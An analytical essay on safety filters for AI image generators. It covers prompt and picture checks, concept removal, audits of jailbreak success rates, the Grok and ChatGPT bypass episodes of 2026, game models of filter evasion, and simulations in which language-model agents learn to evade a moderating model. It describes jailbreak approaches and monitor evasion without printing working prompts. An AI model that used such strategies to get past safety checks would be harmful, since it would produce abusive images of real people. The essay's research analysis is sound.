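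A check that examines only the picture gives it the same score however the user asked for it. Visual synonyms and rare languages don't help once the picture shows the forbidden thing. But the wording still affects what the generator draws, so a user can look for a request that produces a picture that scores just below the threshold.

A picture check adds less to a prompt filter if the two tend to miss the same requests. If each misses 10% of forbidden requests and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% get past both. But requests that get past a prompt filter may produce subtler pictures, as the reworded video requests described earlier did. If the picture check misses 40% of those, 4% get through. That is four times as many as if the mistakes were unrelated, but still far fewer than the 10% that get past the prompt filter alone.

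Picture checks sometimes miss even blatant images. *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (Axios, July 2026) reported that the security company Mindgard had obtained pictures of nude women and bloody body parts from Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot, with a simple prompt that never explicitly asked for them. The technique had already worked on ChatGPT, despite the layers that Malwarebytes lists. The prompt gave a text filter little to detect, so blocking the results was mainly a job for a picture check, though one prompt can't show how often such checks fail.

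### Refusing to draw and being unable to draw

Developers can also change the model itself in two ways. One is to train it to refuse by showing it forbidden requests together with the response they want. The model then declines requests it recognises as forbidden, but it may still be able to draw the picture. Refusal training depends partly on wording, because a sufficiently unusual request may not resemble the ones the model learned to decline.

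Concept removal is meant to make a model unable to draw a particular thing. Developers alter the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. *MacPrompt* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes several versions, including retraining the model to avoid the concept and suppressing the concept while the picture takes shape. If removal were complete, it would not depend on how a request was worded, just as a picture check doesn't, because the model would be unable to draw the concept.

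So far, removal seems far from complete. Ye and colleagues tested open models from which developers had removed sexual or violent content, and disguised prompts brought it back in up to 92% of tests for sexual content and up to 90% for violence. These are the highest rates, not typical ones, but they would be much lower if the concepts were gone. The removal probably broke mostly the link between the usual words and the picture, and left other routes to it intact.

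Removal may also have limits. A model that can draw people and red liquid can draw something that looks like an injury, even if it has never learned the concept of gore. Removing everything that could contribute to a forbidden picture would ruin the model for ordinary use.

Partial removal can still make content harder to generate. In the *Moderator* study, most volunteers failed to get the removed content within 15 attempts. In a model that people download, partial removal is also more useful than a separate checker, which they can switch off. Someone with the weights can retrain the model, but that takes more skill than switching off a checker.

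### Who decides whether an attack worked?

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of test attempts that yield forbidden content. A large test can produce many thousands of pictures, so most researchers use another program to identify the forbidden ones.

The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of attack. Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models*, scored several attacks with three automatic judges. For one attack on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the success rates were 50%, 43% and 1%. The judges may have defined harm differently, but any one of these numbers alone would give a misleading impression of the generator.

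*RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, September 2026) is the most thorough audit of such judges. It compared automatic judges with human labels on about 1,300 generated pictures. The labellers rated each picture as no or weak violation, borderline, or explicit violation, and only explicit violations counted as successes.

The table gives the results for nudity on three commercial systems. Each cell lists the judge's precision, then its recall, measured against the human labels.

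| Judge | DALL·E 3 | GPT-Image-2 | Nano Banana 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 67% / 8% | 71% / 24% | 17% / 5% |
| CLIP-NSFW | 25% / 11% | 63% / 57% | 28% / 77% |
| InternVL2 | 35% / 79% | 33% / 95% | 29% / 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with detailed written criteria | 67% / 70% | 68% / 71% | 56% / 91% |

NudeNet, a widely used nudity detector, missed 92% of the explicit pictures from DALL·E 3. InternVL2, a general model for text and images, caught most of them, but about two-thirds of the pictures it flagged weren't explicit. Gemini did best overall, partly because Kharlapenko and colleagues had revised its instructions after studying its mistakes in pilot runs, but about a third of the DALL·E 3 pictures it flagged weren't explicit.

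These detectors would do better on ordinary pictures. The commercial systems had already run their own checks, so any explicit picture they delivered had passed an automatic check, and other detectors are likely to miss the same ones. The tests also produced many suggestive pictures that were not violations, which makes false alarms more common. But an operator who added NudeNet as a second picture check would be running it on pictures selected in the same way, so it would add very little.

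A weak judge does even more damage when an attack program learns from it. The program gets credit for any picture the judge accepts, so it can learn to make harmless pictures that the judge wrongly accepts. In one run of an earlier attack, the attack's own judge gave a success rate of 100%, while Gemini found no violations. In another, NudeNet counted 17 of 33 prompts as successful, but Gemini accepted only 3 of the 990 pictures.

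The human labels aren't a perfect standard either. Kharlapenko and colleagues measured agreement between labellers with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if people agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. It ranged from 0.46 to 0.57 for nudity and from 0.24 to 0.38 for hate, violence, suicide and self-injury. The labellers came from the research team, whose members work for White Circle, a company in the field. They were partly judging their own attack against other people's, so they had a reason to be strict about the older attacks, although strictness would have lowered their own results too.

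### What gets through current systems

Kharlapenko and colleagues then reran earlier attacks and had people check the results. Three of the attacks, including the one by Ye and colleagues, produced no confirmed violations on DALL·E 3, though they roughly matched their published results on the open models they were designed for. Overall, reported success rates of up to roughly 30% fell to near zero on current commercial systems.

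Part of the drop comes from better judging, and part probably comes from operators blocking the prompts the attacks relied on. Imperfect copies of the attacks may also explain some of it, because several attacks depended on private data or carefully chosen starting prompts that Kharlapenko and colleagues didn't have.

Their own automated search did better. It looked for general approaches instead of refining individual prompts, then reused the best approaches. The table shows the results for nudity in this second stage.

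| System | Prompts successful according to Gemini | Prompts successful according to people |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 24.4% | 13.3% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 15.8% | 9.5% |
| GPT-Image-2, default setting | 5.1% | 3.3% |

The search requested three pictures for each prompt and counted the prompt as successful if at least one was explicit, so the rates are higher than they would be per picture. If the three pictures were independent, a rate of 13.3% per prompt would mean that about 4.7% of pictures were explicit, since 1 − (1 − 0.047)³ ≈ 0.133. The rates also don't measure how likely a first attempt is to succeed, because the search had already requested 2,500 pictures from each system to find its best approaches.

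Some image generators are easier to get past. On Leonardo.ai, people confirmed 40.1% of prompts as successful during the first stage alone, compared with 5.2% on DALL·E 3.

The results were often much worse for content other than nudity. For most of these categories, Kharlapenko and colleagues multiplied Gemini's success rate by its precision on a labelled sample instead of checking every picture by hand. If Gemini accepted 38.1% of prompts and was right about half the time, the estimate was 19.1%.

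| Content | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-injury | 0.9% | 47.0% | 11.2% |
| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% |
| Hate | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% |
| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% |

These estimates are rough, and for self-injury and violence the team had to use a different language model to write the prompts for DALL·E 3. But the differences between rows are too large to ignore. Nudity is fairly easy to define, and companies have worked on detecting it for years, while judging whether an image is violent depends more on context, such as whether a red liquid looks like blood.

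Kern (2026), in *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*, a Swiss news report on White Circle's work, describes newer models as reportedly even more vulnerable to attempts to generate forbidden nudes. The rates above don't support this, since both newer systems did better than DALL·E 3 on nudity. The rates are consistent with greater vulnerability for self-injury and violence.

These rates are well below the 49% to 74% that Mustafa and colleagues reported for simple rewording on Gemini, Sora, Grok and Qwen, except for self-injury on Nano Banana 2 (47.0%) and nudity on Leonardo.ai (40.1%). The two teams tested mostly different systems, and part of the gap probably comes from what each counted as a violation.

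None of the results for commercial systems can separate the picture check's effect from that of the other layers, because outsiders receive only a picture or a refusal. To isolate that effect, Kharlapenko and colleagues put OpenAI's moderation tool around FLUX.2, a generator they could run themselves, and changed only the threshold for blocking finished pictures.

With the picture check set to a permissive threshold of 0.85, two earlier attack programs produced forbidden pictures in 8.3% and 13.0% of attempts. Tightening the threshold to 0.05 reduced both rates to 0%. Training the programs against the strict threshold from the start didn't help, because they had almost no successes to learn from. A strict picture check can therefore remove forbidden pictures and also deprive an attacker of the feedback needed to improve.

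In small runs, the researchers' own search still succeeded against the strict threshold with 2.87% of prompts, as judged by Gemini. The comparison covered only attacks, so it doesn't show how many harmless images, such as statues and swimmers, a threshold of 0.05 would block. False positives could be a serious problem, given that the classifier discussed earlier flagged up to 60% of generated textures.

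The audit also bears on prediction 5, that individual phrasings would stop working while the general approaches behind them lasted. The first half looks right. Kharlapenko and colleagues tried 2,048 prompts that another team had released after attacking an old version of Stable Diffusion. About 0.8% worked on DALL·E 3, as judged by Gemini, and none worked on GPT-Image-2. These prompts may never have worked on either system, so the result shows that phrasings transfer badly between systems, not that they expire. The near-zero results for attacks once reported to work on DALL·E 3 are better evidence that phrasings expire, but bad judging may have exaggerated the original successes.

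The evidence for the second half is that the general approaches worked across different scenes and could give a search on a new system a head start. On DALL·E 3, reusing the best approaches raised the confirmed success rate from 5.2% to 13.3%. But the tests don't show whether they would still work several months later, especially as the team contacted the affected companies before publishing.

### What ten attempts can do

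A success rate of 13% may sound low, but people can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ.

The table uses roughly the confirmed nudity rates for DALL·E 3 and GPT-Image-2, with 1% for comparison. Each attempt is one prompt and three pictures.

| Attempts | *s* = 13% | *s* = 3.3% | *s* = 1% |
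|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 3.3% | 1% |
| 10 | 75% | 29% | 10% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 81% | 39% |

Two filters can both stop the great majority of attempts and still differ a lot in how well they stop someone who persists. If 13% of attempts succeed, ten are usually enough to get past the filter, whereas at 1%, nine people in ten would still have failed after ten attempts, and many would presumably have given up.

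Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, though, because some requests may be almost hopeless while others are easy. Suppose half of users have an approach that works 25% of the time, and the other half have one that works 1% of the time. The average is still 13%, but after ten attempts 94% of the first group and 10% of the second have succeeded. That is 52% overall instead of 75%.

As with prompt filters, the figure rises if attackers learn from refusals and falls if their accounts are suspended. The 13% comes from a search that already had plenty of practice, so that column of the table applies to a well-equipped attacker who doesn't get suspended. Most users would do considerably worse.

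### Pictures that break no rule

Before a check can find a forbidden picture, a company has to decide what to forbid. The *Guardian* tested those decisions in October 2026. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) reports that the newspaper asked four chatbots to edit portraits of women. ChatGPT and Grok removed a woman's hijab, a head covering worn by many Muslim women, but refused to remove a dress. Gemini refused to remove the hijab at first, then produced a picture of the woman without it when the testers reworded the request. Claude couldn't edit images, and replied that it wouldn't have removed the hijab anyway.

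The portraits were AI-generated, so no real woman was exposed. The test followed a French member of parliament's posting of a photograph of a real Muslim woman, altered to remove her hijab and long-sleeved dress. It isn't clear what software was used to alter it.

ChatGPT explained that taking off a dress exposes the body, while taking off a hijab only changes a head covering. It then accepted that showing a woman's hair can seriously violate her privacy or her religious practice. A chatbot's account of its own refusals is poor evidence of how its filters work, but this one matches the systems' behaviour. They enforced a rule about nudity, which doesn't cover a bare head.

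A more accurate picture check wouldn't have helped, because the edited picture shows a woman with uncovered hair, as many harmless portraits do. Any harm would depend on what the edit changed and whether she agreed to it. To catch this, the operator would need to compare the two pictures and have a rule about religious clothing.

That rule would be hard to write, because a woman might want to see herself with a different hairstyle, and an illustrator might want to show the same character at home and in the street. A rule that allows edits only with the subject's permission would cover many of these cases, but a system that receives only a photograph can't tell who is in it or what they agreed to. Gemini initially refused on the grounds that it couldn't alter real people without permission, although the woman in the portrait didn't exist.

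Tencent avoided this difficulty by banning particular photographs, so it didn't have to define what made them objectionable. An image generator's operator can't ban particular pictures that don't exist yet. The operator needs a concept that a classifier or a written rule can express, and people have to agree on that concept well enough to label examples. In the audit, people agreed only moderately even about nudity.

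This limits prediction 7, that checks on the picture would stay effective for longer than checks on words. The evidence on nudity mostly supports the prediction. Tightening a picture check stopped attacks that had been adapted to get past a looser one, and the newest system in the audit was the hardest to get an explicit picture from. However, the audit covers only one point in time, and nobody has tracked the same picture check and prompt filter over several years to see which loses effectiveness first.

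The prediction depended on gore being as easy to recognise as nudity, which now looks doubtful. The estimated success rate for graphic violence is around 20% on two of the most recent systems, so the problem is far from solved. Where the harm depends on consent or religious meaning, a picture check may have nothing visible to detect, and prediction 7 doesn't apply.

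## How does the contest develop over time?

Each test described so far measured a filter at one moment. But operators change their filters after a failure, and users change their requests after a refusal, so a success rate measured in June may no longer hold in September. In the usual cycle, an operator restricts something, people find a way round it, and the operator notices and adds a new restriction.

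The cycle could continue indefinitely, settle at a level of evasion that neither side finds worth changing, or fade out because people get their images elsewhere. More than one of these can happen at once. For example, the wordings that get past the filter may change every week while the number of forbidden images produced stays about the same.

### A simple game

Suppose someone would spend up to *V* minutes to get a forbidden picture. Each attempt takes *c* minutes and succeeds with probability *s*. A failed attempt also carries an expected penalty of *k* minutes. For example, a 2% chance of losing an account that would take 250 minutes to replace gives *k* = 5.

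Another attempt is worth making if

*sV* > *c* + (1 − *s*)*k*,

which is the same as

*s* > (*c* + *k*) / (*V* + *k*).

If each attempt takes two minutes and there is no penalty, a casual user who thinks the picture is worth 10 minutes of their time gives up once the success rate falls below 20%, while a committed user who thinks it is worth 100 minutes keeps going until the rate falls below 2%.

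Suppose that each day 800 casual and 200 committed users want a forbidden picture, and the operator also receives 100,000 innocent requests. Anyone who finds it worthwhile keeps trying until they get one picture. The operator can choose among four settings.

| Setting | Success rate per attempt | Innocent requests refused | Forbidden pictures without a penalty | Forbidden pictures with a 5-minute penalty |
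|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 50% | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Medium | 15% | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| Strict | 5% | 2,000 | 200 | 0 |
| Very strict | 1% | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

If the operator considers a forbidden picture as bad as 10 wrong refusals, then without a penalty, moving from loose to medium is clearly worthwhile, because it prevents 800 pictures and adds 400 wrong refusals. Moving from medium to strict prevents no more pictures, since the committed users just make more attempts. The very strict setting would stop them, but it would add nearly 48 wrong refusals for each picture prevented. The operator therefore stays at medium, and the game settles there with only the committed users remaining.

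With the penalty, committed users now give up at the strict setting. That setting causes only 7.5 extra refusals for each picture it prevents, so the operator tightens the filter.

Automation has the opposite effect. If software cuts the time per attempt to six seconds and there is no penalty, even casual users will keep trying at any success rate above 1%, so the medium and strict settings will stop nobody.

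A filter can also look more effective than it is when users switch to another tool. If committed users could get the same picture elsewhere with 30 minutes' effort, they wouldn't spend longer than that trying to evade the filter, so the strict setting would drive them away even without a penalty. The operator would count no forbidden pictures, but people would still be making 200 a day with the other tool.

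### The same game in spam filtering

Researchers studied this kind of contest in email long before image generators existed. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled a spam filter that scores each word by whether it is more common in spam or in ordinary mail, and blocks an email if the total is too high. The spammer looks for the cheapest changes that bring the total below the threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than a delivered email is worth.

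In one version, the spammer could add harmless words at a cost of 1 each, and a delivered email was worth 20. If each word lowered the score by half a point, the spammer would disguise an email six points over the threshold, which would need 12 words, but not one 12 points over, which would need 24.

Dalvi and colleagues then built a second filter that took the spammer's best response into account. They tested both filters on 481 spam emails and 2,412 ordinary ones.

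| Spammer's method | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the filter that expected disguise |
|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 94 | not tested |
| Adding harmless words | 481 | 93 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The disguises made the ordinary filter almost useless, and the second filter recovered most of the loss. It wrongly blocked no ordinary emails in the first test and one in the second. But it had a big advantage, because in the model each side knew the other's costs and the filter knew how the spammer would respond. It also handled synonyms, the disguise closest to rewording a prompt, less well than added words.

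When Dalvi and colleagues repeated the added-words game for many rounds, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels as words went in and out of use. The filter learned to stop counting the words spammers added as signs of legitimate mail, so spammers switched to others. Once the old words had become rare in spam, the filter counted them as signs of legitimate mail again, and spammers went back to using them.

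Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, looked for conditions under which such a contest would settle. Their example is a detector that flags computers sending suspiciously many emails. An attacker can send fewer emails to avoid detection, but sending too few isn't profitable. The operator can't keep lowering the limit either, because a lower limit would eventually flag too many legitimate computers. At some point neither side gains by changing its strategy.

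If the operator doesn't like where the contest settles, it has to measure something new or make disguise harder or riskier. A lender, for example, can check whether applicants own the homes they claim to own. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues also found in simulations that a measurement that works well at first may be of little use later. For an image generator, checking the picture is a new measurement, and the threat of losing an account makes failed attempts riskier.

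Their attacker also gets less from a disguised item than from the original, just as the reworded video requests described earlier produced milder results. Someone who has to tone down a request until it passes may end up with something the operator would tolerate anyway.

Real evaders don't know the filter's scores. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek criticised earlier work for assuming they did. They treated learning about the filter as part of the evader's task, and found efficient ways to do it for simple filters that add up scores. An operator can therefore make evaders search harder by making its filter more difficult to learn from, even if the filter makes just as many mistakes.

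### Language models on both sides

Researchers can now simulate the contest with language models. In *Language Evolution for Evading Social Media Regulation via LLM-based Multi-agent Simulation* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2024), agents exchanged information about a banned subject while another model, the supervisor, checked their messages. In two of the three tasks, the supervisor ended the conversation when it found a violation and explained what was wrong. The agents used a log of these violations to revise their approach before the next round.

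In a simulated illegal pet sale, agents running on GPT-4 could reliably avoid the supervisor after about 10 rounds, while those running on the older GPT-3.5 needed about 25. In a simulated forum, four agents had to get ten replies past the supervisor. In the first round, the GPT-4 agents needed 27 attempts and the GPT-3.5 agents needed 102. After ten rounds of adaptation, the averages were about 12 for GPT-4 and 27 for GPT-3.5. The supervisor always ran on GPT-3.5, so the GPT-4 agents had a weaker opponent.

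*Simulation of Language Evolution under Regulated Social Media Platforms* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a later, larger version of this simulation, which combined and altered the agents' strategies from round to round and ran 15 trials of 50 rounds for each of four models. In the pet sale, GPT-4o completed an average of 136 of a possible 250 exchanges per trial, compared with 74 for GPT-4o-mini and 51 for qwen-turbo. When the agents had to convey a four-digit password without mentioning numbers, most did best around round 20, got worse, and then recovered.

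Forty people rated a sample of GPT-4o's successful conversations on a five-point scale, answering questions such as how easily the hidden meaning came across and how plausible the strategies were in real life. The average was at least 3.4 on most questions. The raters knew the agents had been talking under moderation, which probably made the hints easier to spot.

These simulations cover only half of the cycle because the supervisor never learned. They can show that a capable model improves against a fixed filter that explains its decisions, but not whether the contest would settle if both sides adapted. The rounds also can't be converted into days.

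The agents also evaded the supervisor differently from people, mostly using analogies and hints and rarely inventing code words like those on Weibo. Cai and colleagues think this is because developers train commercial models to write conventionally. The 2025 conversations were also private and between two agents, so their evasions didn't have to spread through a community. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations (2025)* treats such agents as tools for studying behaviour guided by norms, and explicitly not as models of human thinking.

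More recent agents can invent codes under some conditions. In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents handling a simulated emergency had tight limits on how much they could write, and could afterwards discuss what had gone wrong. Some developed new, non-English languages with their own grammar, which agents that joined later could learn. But the pressure to invent them came from the length limits, not from a censor.

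### Censorship as friction

Even if evasion is always possible, it may not matter much if few people try it. The political scientist Margaret Roberts uses this idea to explain China's Great Firewall, which blocks many foreign websites. People can get past it with a virtual private network, or VPN, which routes their traffic through a computer abroad, but relatively few do, according to Stanford APARC's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*.

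Roberts compares this kind of censorship to a tax, because it adds small burdens and delays that put off most people but let someone who really wants the information get it. In testimony to the USCC, a US congressional commission on China, Roberts said that many citizens aren't aware of the censorship that affects them, and that only a small proportion take the time to evade it. This is the medium setting in the simple game, where the censor leaves the committed minority alone because stopping them would take too many resources.

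Roberts also describes exceptions. More people look for censored information in a crisis, or when a block suddenly disrupts their habits. China's 2014 block on Instagram is one example. About half of the users in mainland China stopped using Instagram and the other half found a way round the block, according to an Open Technology Fund interview about a study that used location data from Instagram posts.

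People who installed a VPN to reach Instagram could then reach everything else the firewall blocked. In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, Hobbs and Roberts found a sudden increase in the number of people in China visiting Twitter and Facebook, which the government had blocked for years. Some who had shown no interest in politics began to discuss protests happening at the time.

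Censorship can also make people more persistent. According to the South China Morning Post's *Censorship in China*, Roberts found that users became more likely to keep posting about a topic after a platform censored them. The extra likes and comments on altered Instagram hashtags, described earlier, are consistent with this but have other possible explanations.

Friction therefore seems to work best when people barely notice it. Users can easily tell when an image generator refuses a request. A softened picture is closer to Roberts's idea of friction, since the user may not realise that a filter changed it.

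The Instagram block also suggests that suddenly removing something people are used to making could lead some of them to install a downloadable model, which they could then use to make any other forbidden picture. A service that had always refused to make it might not have this effect. Still, Instagram users had friends and followers to lose, so half is probably a high estimate of how many people would go to this much trouble for a picture.

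### Grok, January to July 2026

Grok has recently gone through several rounds of restriction and evasion. Around the start of 2026, people used a new editing feature on X to make sexualised versions of photographs of women and children. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes a post that Grok's account made on or shortly before 3 January: "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them."

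On 9 January, Grok's developer, then called xAI, limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company answered questions with an automated message, "Legacy Media Lies". According to TechSpot (2026), the limit stopped free users from making requests in public replies to Grok, but they could still edit pictures on X's website and in its app.

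On 14 January, X announced that it had "implemented technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing, even for paying subscribers. X also said it would block users from generating such pictures where they were illegal. But reporters at The Verge found that users with free accounts in Britain could still undress women in photographs, often by rephrasing the request.

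Nine Reuters reporters ran a larger test, described in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). They used photographs of themselves, according to dev.ua's *Despite Musk's promises, Grok continues to create sexualized photos of people*, which dates the first round to 14–16 January. Grok produced sexualised pictures for 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had told Grok that the person pictured was vulnerable or would be humiliated by the pictures.

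In a second round soon afterwards, Grok produced such pictures for 29 of 43 prompts. The rate had fallen from 82% to 67%, but with so few prompts the difference could be chance. Malwarebytes reports that systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts, so the technology of the time could block them, and xAI's filter was unusually loose.

The restrictions had a visible effect on Grok's public account, which no longer produced the same flood of sexualised pictures, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Much of the remaining problem was in private use of the chatbot. This is displacement within a single company's products, but it may still have helped some victims, since fewer strangers would see the pictures. However, Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, reports that a think tank's mid-January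 analysis found nudity or sexual activity in the overwhelming majority of the content people made with Grok.

By spring, users were complaining that Grok blocked too much rather than too little. On 30 April, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Grok was blocking edits to pictures it had generated, including minor edits to fully clothed characters. People could still generate new pictures. By the next day, the blocks were easing in one part of the service, and explicit edits were working there again.

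Many users blamed a stricter filter. Others blamed a bug and shared what they said was a customer support reply promising a fix, which PiunikaWeb couldn't confirm. If the cause was a stricter filter, the episode fits the simple game, because the company would have loosened the filter once the refusals began to annoy paying customers. A bug would not be evidence of where the contest settles.

In July, the security company Mindgard reported the simple prompt described earlier. According to Axios, the prompt still worked the weekend before the report, but Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried it. Mindgard said that repeated attempts could eventually succeed. In that case, the filter would slow users down, though not by much if attempts take little effort. Grok's developer, by now called SpaceXAI, didn't respond to Axios, but its terms of service warn that some prompts may lead to sexual or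 violent content.

### ChatGPT, May to September 2026

Mindgard had already used the same technique on ChatGPT. It sent OpenAI a report in May and apparently got no answer, according to Malwarebytes. The BBC then asked OpenAI about the finding and published its own report in June. The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026) gives OpenAI's reply: "After investigating this trend, we've introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt."

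By 19 June the researchers were saying that small changes still got past the safeguards, according to TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026). InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026) reports that Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, described a game of cat and mouse in which each new protection leads to new ways round it.

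These dates allow a rough comparison with the earlier model of turnover. If the weakness stayed open for three weeks after Mindgard's report, and the researchers needed a day to find a variant, a working bypass existed about 95% of the time (21/22). The exact dates aren't public, but OpenAI would have had to respond far faster to lower that figure much. Fixing the whole approach also helps more than fixing one prompt faster.

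The case is also some of the best evidence for the second half of prediction 5, that general approaches would outlast individual phrasings. This approach still worked after one company's fix, and then worked on another company's model. But Mindgard's business is finding such weaknesses, so it had more skill and more reason to persist than most users. Nobody has reported how many ordinary users found the variants.

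OpenAI released Images 2.5 in September. According to its system card, the safety measures have the same foundations as those of Images 2.0, with additions for new risks.

### Penalties, identity checks and the law

Operators and governments can also make evasion harder or riskier without improving the filter. Account limits are the simplest way, but they can also catch innocent users. At the strict setting in the simple game, the filter wrongly refuses 2,000 requests a day, so if each refusal carried a 2% chance of suspension, 40 innocent people would lose their accounts every day. PiunikaWeb reports that Grok locked some users out after wrongly flagging their content as child sexual abuse material.

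Suspensions also do little if people can open new accounts easily. Requiring payment makes this harder, and in theory helps investigators find out who made a picture. Henry Ajder, an expert on deepfakes, told Nolan that this argument wasn't convincing because people can give false details and use temporary payment methods. Ashley St. Clair, whose photographs people had altered with Grok, said that many of the accounts targeting her were already verified.

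A stronger identity check would deter more people, but it would also require everyone else to identify themselves to make harmless pictures. Similarly, logging prompts and pictures can help the police or a victim's lawyer after the event, but most of the users logged will have done nothing wrong.

The law can raise the expected penalty much more than a suspension can. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes of identifiable people without their consent, or to threaten to. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such pictures within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act doesn't cover making a deepfake of an adult without sharing it or threatening to. British law makes creating one a crime too, and according to TechSpot, that is why X blocked these pictures there.

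How much this deters people depends on how likely they think they are to be caught. Suppose someone considers a conviction as bad as losing 1,000 hours. A one-in-10,000 chance of conviction would then deter them as much as 6 extra minutes of work per attempt, about the same as the account penalty in the game. A one-in-a-million chance would be equivalent to less than 4 seconds. These laws also don't cover gore or nude pictures of invented adults, so they can't replace a filter for those.

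Governments can also put pressure on the company. In the Grok case, Britain's media regulator and California's attorney general opened investigations, and the European Commission ordered X to keep relevant documents until the end of 2026. Quartz reports that Indonesia had temporarily blocked Grok and that the Philippines was about to do so, while 28 advocacy groups asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. In the game, such measures increase the operator's loss from each forbidden picture, giving it a reason to accept more wrong refusals. X introduced restrictions on 9 and 14 January, during this outcry, so the pressure probably worked to some extent.

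### Do people go elsewhere?

None of these measures works on a model that someone runs at home, because there is no account to suspend and no company keeping a log. "Nudify" services, which sell sexualised edits of photographs, do have operators, but those operators want to produce the pictures that other companies block. Legal action can still make these services harder to find or pay. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such sites and said the sites had received more than 200 million visits in six months.

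The best available comparison between these services and a mainstream tool comes from the researcher Genevieve Oh. She found that over 24 hours in early January, Grok's account on X posted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying pictures an hour. The five other leading sites for sexualised deepfakes averaged 79 an hour. If that was the average for each site, the five together produced 395 an hour, and Grok produced about 17 times as many.

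The gap comes partly from what Oh counted. "Sexually suggestive" covers milder pictures than those on a dedicated site, and people may use nudify services without posting the results. Even so, the gap suggests that many people who would make such a picture with one message on X wouldn't look for a special service. If all of them had moved to those five sites after the restrictions, the sites' output would have needed to grow about 18-fold.

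No published count compares the sites before and after 14 January, so the amount of displacement is unknown. Displacement to downloadable models is even harder to measure, since nobody sees what people make with them. The people who move may also be the most harmful users, in which case even a little displacement could matter a great deal to their victims.

This evidence partly supports prediction 6. Casual users seem to give up when a filter or a block adds enough trouble, as most people do behind the Great Firewall. It is also well established that some people persist, as the Instagram hashtags and VPN use show. But the prediction was that they would be a minority, and after the Instagram block they were about half. The Grok figures are inconclusive because X removed a public feature as well as tightening a filter, and nobody followed individual users to see who stopped.

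The prediction also depends on other tools remaining inconvenient. Committed users will put up with a difficult installation, but casual users might also switch to a downloadable model if one became as easy to use as an app.
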